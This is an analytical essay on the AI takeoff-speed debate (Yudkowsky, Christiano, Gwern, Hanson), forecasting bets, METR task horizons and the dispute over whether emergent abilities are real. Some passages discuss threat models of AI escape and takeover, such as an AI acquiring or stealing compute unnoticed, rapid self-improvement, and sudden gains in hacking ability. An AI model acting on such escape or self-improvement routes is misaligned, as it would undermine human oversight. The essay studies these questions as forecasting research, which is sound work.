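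The commenter who had defended Gwern took the absence of such forecasts as evidence that they were too hard to make, since being able to predict a model's abilities from its size would be worth a great deal of money. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a company that could make such forecasts would have good reason to keep them private. The commenter did concede that OpenAI's decision to pay for GPT-3 was a rough forecast that scale would bring a large overall gain.

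When asked for a metric, Yudkowsky answered that milestones are what matter, and that they are hard to define even in hindsight. He could say that GPT-3 was the first model people found useful without retraining, but he could not make that precise enough to bet on, and he could not have written it down in 2018. He compared the situation to wanting to know when humans will land on the moon and being told only that their brains have grown along a smooth trend.

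Yudkowsky did offer one guess, that a model of about GPT-3's size could translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker if researchers found the right way to train it. He gave no date, and Christiano didn't find the guess surprising, so they had nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky often said that his statements about the near future expressed ignorance and that gradualists, who claimed to see more order, should make their predictions first. But one commenter observed that he seemed to expect roughly gradual progress until the foom itself, in which case successful gradualist forecasts would not change his mind until too late. His position is consistent, but very little that happens before the foom could count against it.

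### The mathematics bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six very hard problems. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. If an AI did, Yudkowsky would receive one bit of credit, which matches the base-2 logarithm of 16/8. If none did, the same rule would give Christiano about 0.13 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 92/84.

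Even for this bet, on a public contest with official marks, the terms needed some negotiation. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, where Christiano recorded the bet, he agreed with a reader that solving the "hardest problem" might be easier for a machine than winning gold. Some types of problem are hard for people but easy for machines, and the organisers might put one of those in the hardest slot.

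Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems. OpenAI's model scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. This milestone came less than four years after Christiano wrote that it was significantly more than five years away. He had also guessed that in five years automated solvers would solve about 10% of suitable problems from the contest's shortlist.

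The result shows that Christiano underestimated the speed of progress, not that progress jumped. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. If so, the medal arrived abruptly because the contest has a cut-off, and the ability behind it had been growing for some time. This resembles the Go example, except that here somebody had marked the human level on the chart beforehand, and the forecasters still misjudged when AI would reach it.

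### Steinhardt's middle position

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took a position between the two camps in *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts from early 2022. He borrowed the title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of simple things behave in ways that nobody would guess from the parts. One of Steinhardt's examples was uranium, which starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is packed together.

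Steinhardt expected models to keep changing qualitatively as they grew, and he counted few-shot learning as a change that had already happened. He therefore thought researchers could not rely on current trends alone and should take thought experiments about future systems more seriously than most did. He also argued, against the pessimists, that findings about current models carry over surprisingly far to later ones, even across such changes. For takeoff, this means that experiments on weak models are worth doing, although they will not reveal everything. That position gives Christiano's side more credit than Gwern did.

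He had also paid professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on several benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, they expected the best model to score about 13% in June 2022. The actual score was 50%. One of his doctoral students forecast 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. That student later worked at OpenAI and announced its gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* records. Everybody agreed on the metric and it was smooth enough, so these errors came from expecting scores to rise too slowly, not from the difficulty of specifying milestones.

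### How the written forecasts turned out

Gwern had mocked the gradualists for not writing their predictions down. In May 2022 he published his own predictions for the next two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. An outside evaluation followed in October 2024, and Gwern has since added his own verdicts, some dated 2025. The table uses his verdicts except in the last two rows, where he gave none.

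| Forecast of May 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong; Gwern calls it his most important error |
| Neural networks will displace older methods for data in tables | Largely right |
| Somebody will build a music generator | Right; the companies Suno and Udio did |
| Large image models will resist adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool them, without special methods | Unproven; researchers abandoned the question |
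| Models trained continuously will keep learning without forgetting | Supported by research, but not yet in practical use |
| A larger successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for games, robotics and chat, will act as a general agent | Unknown; Google redirected DeepMind to chatbots |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Doubtful; by 2024 Waymo ran driverless taxis in several American cities |
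| Automated theorem proving may be close to a sudden advance | Right, though a little late; a Google system reached IMO silver standard in July 2024 |

He attached no probabilities to these forecasts, so nobody can score them precisely, and his own verdicts may be generous. The forecasts are also about fields and products. None of them gives the loss at which a particular ability would appear, so they do not contradict his claim that nobody can make such a prediction.

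Gwern's largest forecasting error is the most useful for the takeoff dispute. He had expected companies to use their models out of public view, for example to rank search results. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by his account it alarmed the other large companies into dropping their caution. He describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, and says nobody at OpenAI foresaw its popularity. The largest sudden effect of AI in those years therefore came from easier access, with only a modest gain in ability. Neither a better theory of stacked S-curves nor a chart of benchmark scores would have predicted it.

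Forecasting abilities in words was harder than extending trend lines, but it sometimes worked. In August 2021, three months before Gwern's comment, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* rates 19 of the story's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as totally correct. The technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society, and Kokotajlo tended to underestimate the models. Experts as a group did worse. In mid-2022, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, or answer factual questions better than an expert using a search engine. They expected both to take years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months.

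### METR's task lengths as the missing scale

The closest thing yet to the rating Gwern wanted is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

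*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Over this period, models went from being unable to do particular tasks to doing them routinely, but the horizon rose fairly steadily.

janus's arithmetic suggests why this could happen. A model that gets 95% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 14 steps in a row. At 99% it can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can manage 693. If the rate of mistakes keeps falling by the same proportion every month, the length of task grows exponentially, even though any particular task switches from failure to success within a short time. Real tasks are messier than this, but the jumps and the smooth trend can have the same cause.

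The trend also gives forecasts that can be proved wrong. METR's January table showed a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, the slower rate predicts a horizon of about 7 hours six months later, and the faster one about 15 hours. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. The comparison is rough, because in March METR corrected its method and cut recent values by up to 20%. Still, a forecaster would have been right about the order of magnitude and could have explained the prediction in advance in terms people understand, which no one could do with perplexity. A forecaster who relied on the longer history would have predicted too slow a rise, as Christiano did with the olympiad.

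The measure does not answer a large part of Gwern's complaint. Its tasks are well defined and mostly checked automatically, so it covers little of the work that depends on other people, vague instructions or months of context. A 50% success rate is also too low for most uses, and the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are several times shorter. Nobody has established what task length on METR's scale would mean that a model could take over a company's network or carry out AI research alone, and people may not agree on that length until after a model has done it. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and could place Claude Mythos Preview only at 16 hours or more.

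## Sudden gains on tasks: the evidence and the dispute over how it was measured

When Gwern and Christiano argued in November 2021, the standard example of an ability that had appeared abruptly was GPT-3's arithmetic, and nobody had counted such cases. In 2022 researchers counted dozens. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how testers scored the answers.

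### Predictable loss, unpredictable tasks

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) combined both camps' evidence in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that a model's loss improves predictably with scale, and its average score over many tasks tends to improve too, but any particular ability may appear suddenly and without warning. They compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day. They worked at Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, and several of them, including Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish, had written the scaling-law papers.

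Besides arithmetic, they pointed to exam questions and programming. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. On a set of programming problems, the share of working programs generated by a Google model rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after very little gain over the previous hundredfold increase. The programming result is weak evidence of a jump, since the early part of an ordinary S-curve also looks like this.

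Ganguli and colleagues also argued that because developers can predict the fall in loss, a large training run is a fairly safe investment, so they will keep building larger models whose particular abilities they cannot foresee. Some abilities may even go unnoticed after training because nobody has yet tried a prompt that elicits them. In a mild example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on GPT-3, found that the right prompts would get it to discuss any topic. People can therefore discover an ability long after a model acquired it, and the discovery may be sudden even if the model acquired the ability gradually.

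### How many abilities arrived suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Scores stay close to guessing up to some scale, then rise well above that level. The table gives three of their cases, with the scores for addition and MMLU taken from OpenAI's and Ganguli's papers.

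| Task | Before the rise | After the rise | Increase in compute between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3 series) | 8.4% with 13 billion parameters | 80.4% with 175 billion | 14 times |
| MMLU exam questions (Gopher series) | About 25%, the same as guessing, with 7.1 billion | 60% with 280 billion | 43 times |
| Word in Context, on whether a word means the same in two sentences (PaLM series) | About as good as guessing with 62 billion | Well above guessing with 540 billion | 9 times |

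The last column is a reason for caution because DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so MMLU scores could have risen steadily across that gap.

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the Word in Context task. OpenAI's researchers, among the most experienced developers in the field, suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and they suggested trying a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's larger PaLM, which also reads only from left to right, later beat guessing, so more scale turned out to be enough.

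Wei and colleagues then sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-bench by hand. Their published lists contain 58 tasks on which scores rose smoothly with model size, 67 on which they rose suddenly, and 45 on which no model beat guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because the test had too few questions. The 67 tasks with sudden gains, about a third of the total, were emergent by their definition. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. A fairly low share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks were, although the earliest examples came from those subjects.

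Two of the paper's co-authors made these decisions together, and they admitted that "near guessing" is partly a matter of opinion. The BIG-bench organisers had a formula for finding breakthrough tasks, which Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce. It takes a series of models in order of size, with scores $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$, and divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model to the next:

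$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\,\frac{\max y - \min y}{\sqrt{\text{median of }(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The sign is positive if the model with the best score is larger than the model with the worst. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the scores span 80.25 points and the median step between neighbouring models is 0.25 points, so the result is 321. Eight models whose scores rose by the same total in equal steps would get 7. But the formula ignores how far apart the models are in size, so it counts the fourteenfold gap before GPT-3 as one step like any other.

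The scale at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat guessing while GPT-3 and the largest version of LaMDA, another Google model, did not, although both were larger and had used more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training text and differences in design as possible reasons. A developer can therefore reach the threshold for an ability without using more training compute.

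Techniques can also have thresholds of scale. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. With LaMDA this gave no advantage until training compute reached about $10^{23}$ operations, roughly a third of GPT-3's. A researcher who tried it only on small models would have concluded that it was useless. But once people know a technique works, they often find a way to use it in smaller models. Google first found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more. Another group soon got the same behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

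### Abilities that appear during a single training run

Some researchers looked for sudden changes inside one model as it trained, and they could sometimes see what had caused them.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a news story mentions Ada Quimby and the word "Ada" comes up again, an induction head makes "Quimby" more probable as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each word a record of the word before it. The induction head uses these records to find the word that followed "Ada" last time. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that were never in the training text, so it is a simple way of learning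 from a prompt.

The team, also at Anthropic, measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In language models of every size with more than one layer, most of this gain appeared during a short period early in training, just as the induction heads formed. The loss curve has a bump at the same point. When the researchers altered the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the gain shifted too, and when they disabled the heads in small models, much of the gain disappeared. For large models their evidence was mainly correlational, and they hypothesized that induction heads explain most learning from context.

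Later experiments on very small networks support the link between induction heads and the sudden change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a network that at first picked at random between the two labels in its prompt, then abruptly reached 99.99% accuracy as its induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a similar network to changes in 19 quantities, three of which make up the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head still formed, slightly faster than before.

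The other well-known case is grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on artificial problems with exact rules. A network would memorise its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. Then, sometimes long afterwards, its accuracy on new examples rose to 100%. This took longer when the network had fewer training examples.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network did modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle. Once the researchers understood this mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at each earlier point in training. It had grown gradually during the long stretch when accuracy on new examples was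 flat. Accuracy rose suddenly when the mechanism was complete and the network dropped its memorised answers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, calls such a quantity a progress measure. The main limitation it gives is that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier stages. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction that people could find smooth trends under a sudden event once they knew where to look. Jacob Steinhardt, who held the middle position in the 2022 debate, was one of Nanda's co-authors. Their work gives some support to his view that thresholds are real and that studying weak systems is still worthwhile, but so far its fullest explanations are of toy problems.

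Grokking also depends a good deal on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of a network's weights. They produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic problems where others had found it.

### Why training time differs from model scale

Olsson's and Nanda's graphs each show how one network changes during training, while Wei's compare finished networks of different sizes. A jump on one kind of graph doesn't necessarily appear on the other.

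A sudden change during training generally produces a jump across model sizes only if the smaller models finish training before the change happens or are too small for it to happen at all. Induction heads, for example, form early in the training of every model with more than one layer, so a graph of these models after training shows no jump. Single-layer networks cannot form them, which may partly explain the lump that Kaplan's single-layer networks made at the small end of his otherwise straight line.

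The two kinds of jump also call for different precautions. A jump across sizes makes a forecast made before training a large model wrong. A jump within a run can happen after the forecast has come true, and developers can catch it only by testing saved copies during training. Grokking may be less relevant to large language models than induction heads are, because in its original form a network must first memorise a tiny set of examples completely. Language models train on hundreds of billions of tokens and can memorise only a small part of them.

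### Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, at Stanford, accepted the published scores and offered a different cause for their shape. Suppose the loss per token, $L(N)$, falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, and an answer is $k$ tokens long. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, then approximately

$$p = e^{-L(N)}, \qquad \text{exact-match accuracy} = p^{k}, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} = k(1-p)$$

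where $p$ is the probability of getting one token right. Exact-match accuracy gives credit only if every token is correct, and it follows the same arithmetic that janus had used for long chains of steps. Take a five-digit answer with one token per digit. At a loss of 0.69 nats per token, a model gets each digit right half the time, so it has 2.5 wrong digits on average and an exact-match accuracy of 3%. At 0.105 nats, it averages half a wrong digit and an accuracy of 59%. The count of wrong digits falls steadily with the loss, while accuracy stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up.

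They named two further causes. Small tests make weak models look worse than they are, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a hundred questions. Graphs with few large models also make gradual improvement look sudden, as with Gopher on MMLU.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden gains came from the choice of metric, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match.

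They found that more than 92% of the BIG-bench tasks Wei had marked as emergent were scored by either exact match or multiple-choice grading, which gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and otherwise none. They then took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer. The jumps disappeared. Finally, they produced jumps where nobody had reported any. Networks that compress and rebuild images made smoothly smaller errors as they grew, but counting only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff made the ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size.

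The experiments make a strong case that scoring can create a jump, but they are less convincing about how many of the reported jumps it created. Multiple-choice grading and exact match are the natural ways to score any question with one right answer, so the 92% figure would be more informative with the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use them. The GPT-3 test had only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so it could not show whether performance rose smoothly between those two sizes.

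Schaeffer put the claim more strongly in public than in the paper. "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric," he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The paper allows that language models may have emergent abilities, and claims only that some of the reported ones are probably mirages. It also credits the BIG-bench paper with having already noticed that accuracy can appear to improve abruptly on tasks where the loss does not, and with asking whether the metric was partly responsible.

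### What survives a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this objection in their appendix. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved steadily among small LaMDA models that scored at chance, which supports Schaeffer. But on the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the rate of improvement in loss also changed at the scale where scores began to rise sharply. They also tried metrics that give partial credit for written answers, and the jumps remained on all three tasks they checked.

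Schaeffer's group replied that scores on common partial-credit metrics can also change abruptly. BLEU, a standard score for translations, is based on runs of words that match a reference answer. A perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words to match.

On multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that as models grew, the average penalty fell for both the right answer and the wrong ones, which weakens the case for smooth metrics. This can happen if small models are extremely overconfident, even though the probabilities over the options must add up to 1.

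On a test with two options per question, a small model might always put 99% on one option and be right half the time, while a larger model always puts 50% on each. Both are guessing, and both have 50% accuracy if ties count as half. But the average loss on the right answer falls from 2.31 nats to 0.69, and the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.25. Either measure can therefore improve smoothly just because the model has stopped being overconfident. On each of the three multiple-choice tasks, accuracy rose at the scale where the average probabilities of right and wrong answers diverged.

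So a metric that improves gradually may be measuring something other than the ability in question. This concern applies to Schaeffer's LaMDA result, which relied on the Brier score, but it does not show that most of the smooth improvement came from something else.

Another reply is that when users need the whole answer, an all-or-nothing score measures what they care about, and a jump in that score is a jump in usefulness. An accountant has no use for a total with one wrong digit, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Schaeffer's group conceded some of this, writing that the best metric may depend on human preferences and that they knew of no study of whether people's judgements have thresholds of their own. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the Stanford work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

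Du and colleagues went further and argued that some jumps exist under any metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their finding that certain abilities appear once a model's pre-training loss falls below a threshold, even when the abilities are measured with continuous metrics. They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. If they are right, a laboratory that knows the threshold for an ability can use the scaling laws to estimate which of its models will have it, but no one can locate the threshold until some model has crossed it.

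### Keeping the strict score and adding more models

Ruan and colleagues found their smooth S-curves by testing many more models without changing the metric. On four BIG-bench tasks that Wei had called emergent, they scored dozens of models instead of a handful, still using accuracy and exact match. Many of the weaker models they used to forecast the stronger ones were only slightly better than guessing.

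The table gives the typical forecasting error, which is the square root of the mean squared error they report. The last column follows from the steepness of their curves and assumes a developer as efficient as Meta was with its Llama-2 models.

| Task | Error when forecasting from training compute | Error when forecasting from other test scores | Increase in compute that takes the score from 10% to 90% |
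|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 points | 6 points | About 160 times |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 points | 6 points | About 80 times |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 points | 11 points | About 6 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 points | 10 points | About 95 times |

They also published their forecasting formulas in advance, in May 2024. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 newly released models, including a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, and they report that the forecasts held up.

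These results partly support each side. Schaeffer was right that the jumps hide smooth curves, but on these tasks the curves are visible without changing the metric. Wei was right that a forecaster who had only a few models and their training compute would have done badly, with errors as large as 35 points on multiplication. The widths in the last column differ greatly. The fourteenfold step to GPT-3 was large enough to skip the whole rise on three-digit subtraction but far too small to skip the rise on Persian questions.

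Epoch AI found something similar in its 2023 study. The scores it forecast worst were often on multiple-choice tasks, as one would expect from Schaeffer's argument.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The dispute continues but has narrowed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still presents Wei's definition followed by Schaeffer's objection, and describes the suddenness as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under an all-or-nothing metric but gradually under a finer one. This is partly a question of definition, since the two sides can agree on all the measurements and still answer it differently.

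*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) shows that researchers use "emergence" to mean different things. Some mean a sudden jump on a benchmark as models grow. Others mean any ability that developers did not explicitly train for, such as legal reasoning or drawing analogies, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

Schaeffer's paper split emergence into sharpness, where an ability goes from absent to present over a small change in scale, and unpredictability, where nobody can tell in advance at what scale this will happen. An ability can emerge sharply and still be predictable, as with three-digit subtraction, which Ruan's group could forecast to within about 11 points. The distinction matters for the takeoff dispute because a sharp but predicted jump still leaves time to prepare. Evidence since 2022 has weakened the claim of unpredictability more than the claim of sharpness, although most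 of the successful forecasts concern tasks that people already knew how to test.

### Which evidence each side needs

The gradualist argument depends on average performance across tasks improving smoothly, because gradualists expect, as Finnveden did, that most of AI's effect on the world will come from a wide range of tasks. In Wei's lists, performance rose suddenly on 67 tasks, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. The jumps did not all come at once, which is compatible with Gwern's picture of stacked S-curves with a smooth average. Thresholds bunched at one scale would undermine the gradualist argument.

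People who expect a sudden takeoff can accept that averages rise smoothly. Their case requires a single ability that matters enormously by itself, such as doing AI research or breaking into well-defended computers. That ability would also have to rise sharply between one model and the next, with no graded test showing it coming. Subtraction shows that an ability can rise that abruptly. Researchers can create graded tests for abilities they have thought of, for example by counting how many stages of a simulated break-in a model completes instead of recording only whether it got in.

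It is still unclear whether abilities of that importance behave like subtraction or like answering questions in Persian. Research and hacking both involve long chains of steps, which tends to make success abrupt, but they also use many separate skills, and people can benefit from a system that has only some of them. The 67 tasks on Wei's list include guessing a film from emojis and telling whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and none of them would change the world if a model suddenly mastered it.

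## Scale against insight: whether GPT-3 undercut the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion

GPT-3 reopened the question of what makes AI improve, which Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated in 2008. Yudkowsky's account of foom, a sudden intelligence explosion, had depended on a few deep insights, whereas most of GPT-3's gains came from a bigger budget. Some readers thought this weakened the case for foom, but Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he himself had predicted.

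### Three claims inside foom

Foom combines three claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. General ability comes from a few simple ideas, not from a great many specialised parts.
2. The decisive step is a new insight that one group has and its rivals lack.
3. An AI past that step improves itself.

GPT-3 is good evidence that a simple design can be general, and it counts against the idea that generality requires a secret insight. It did no AI research, so it is not evidence about self-improvement.

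In Yudkowsky's picture these two claims support each other. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's testable predictions, notes that he once put the number of missing insights at about ten. A single team could conceivably find ten. But a simple recipe is easy to copy once somebody publishes it, so the team keeps its lead only if its rivals don't know the recipe, don't believe in it or can't afford it.

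### Progress that money could buy

Most of what went into GPT-3 was public. The transformer design dated from 2017, much of the training text came from the open web, and OpenAI had published the curve showing how loss falls with scale four months earlier. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the architecture obsolete and the training method about as crude as possible. Any company with enough money and good engineers could have tried the same thing.

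*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) claims that these models predictably become more capable with investment, even without targeted innovation. It reproduces an OpenAI chart in which one measure of performance follows a consistent trend as training compute increases ten-billionfold, from a small prototype to GPT-4.

GPT-3's reliance on scale is hard to reconcile with the sudden intelligence explosion, or "foom", that Yudkowsky argued for in 2008. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time, and perhaps on one from 1996. GPT-3 was far less capable than a person, yet storing it took 500 to 800 gigabytes. He had also expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a human. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million words, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, well over a thousand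 times as much.

An AI that needs this much hardware would find it hard to grow unnoticed in a basement. It would have to buy, rent or steal more computers, which takes time and is easier to detect.

The review quotes Yudkowsky's answer that recent results depended on huge amounts of compute because of the researchers' limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. The success of scaling cannot refute this, since there may be an undiscovered method that needs far less compute. But it does affect how likely scale is to produce powerful AI before anyone finds that method. If scale gets there first, the first such systems will probably belong to a few rich companies that watch each other closely. Yudkowsky thought that if powerful AI came soon, it would probably use a lot of compute, as current systems did.

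### A general learner against hand-built knowledge

Hanson had made bad predictions too. In 2008 he praised Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts by hand as logical statements, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents. Yudkowsky thought almost none of those contents amounted to knowledge. GPT-3 learned its facts by predicting text, and developers of language models have not needed Cyc.

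The table lists some of the questions on which the review found the two men disagreeing, with its verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is entering knowledge by hand a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms than on compute? | Yes | No | Hanson was right |
| Will an improvement to one AI project help others? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson was right, since most of the field now uses transformers |
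| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson was right, though commenters object that developers still train most new models from scratch |
| Can the right design make up for a lack of human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |

The review gives Hanson a slightly better record overall. One commenter's split verdict roughly matches the distinction between simplicity and secret insight. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly right that AI designs would be very general and that powerful AI might come soon, and that Hanson was clearly right about the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

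Yudkowsky's claim that events favoured him began with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program with a single neural network that became superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalled Hanson's view that an AI would need many components from many companies, and that a newcomer could not quickly replace accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero played better without using centuries of Go theory. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted the original AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress because, he explained, reality "held a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson.

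In late 2021 he applied the same argument to GPT-3. He said Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in each field, but GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he himself had argued it would be. He recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without having a part of the brain for car design. The review couldn't find this argument in the debate, but it did find him predicting that an AI able to replace a human in a job like biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. He was predicting that such an AI would be general, but not that its design would be simple.

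Yudkowsky is right that GPT-3 counts against the view that every job would need a separate tool, since one network, trained in one way, could translate, add and answer trivia questions. But he had expected generality to come from deep insights into architecture, and GPT-3 contained almost no new ones, so its generality was unexpected under his theory as well as Hanson's.

In response to the AlphaGo Zero argument, Hanson had said that his view always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much human knowledge. That is a fair answer for a Go program, but it doesn't cover GPT-3, which is not narrow. His better defence is that GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his argument that an AI would need the knowledge people have accumulated.

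### Breadth without depth

In a conversation from the same period, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, which he considered close to Christiano's. But it did not convince him that a GPT model with 300 trillion parameters, roughly the number of connections in a human brain, would match a human.

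Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had an advantage in breadth, since it had read more than any person, but lacked depth. In his view, AI could now do "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", and could soon do more of it than the whole human species. Ngo suggested comparing GPT-3 with people at the tenth percentile of intelligence who had studied an economics textbook for a month. Yudkowsky didn't consider this a fair test, because GPT-3 had learned to sound like people arguing about economics, which is not what the textbook would teach. He said that even a future model that held its own in a debate with an economics professor might have no ability to do science, if it was repeating points it had read.

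This makes Yudkowsky's position hard to test, as Ngo told him, and weakens his claim against Hanson. He and Hanson had argued about the kind of general intelligence that lets people invent things. If GPT-3's generality is shallower, it is only indirect evidence about their disagreement. Yudkowsky can fairly say that simple designs generalise more widely than Hanson expected, but not that GPT-3 shows how deep intelligence arises.

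Yudkowsky also had a reason to think that a decisive insight might still be missing. In his comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that an AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He asked where the earlier company was that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He made the same point with chimpanzees and humans, as he had in 2008. He conceded that AI trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step, might follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did, at least for large stacks of transformer layers.

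The evidence since then is mixed. Text prediction alone did leave a gap in hard mathematics, which developers have since narrowed with further training. But Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same month of 2025, so whatever narrowed the gap was not exclusive to one group.

### What Hanson wrote

Hanson wrote very little about GPT-3 and foom while others were arguing over them. In *Foom update*, posted on his blog Overcoming Bias on 6 May, Hanson (2022) admits that he had not written about foom for many years. The post discusses recent AI systems with simple designs, enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets, but does not mention GPT-3 by name.

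He found these systems impressive across many tasks, though still far from replacing people in much of their work. They had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and developers had kept their goals simple and separate from the rest of the system. He therefore saw little support for foom, in which an AI rewrites itself and may change its own values in the process. He also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he counted against a future in which one system far outstrips the others. He called all of this weak evidence, since he believed AI beyond human ability was still a long way off.

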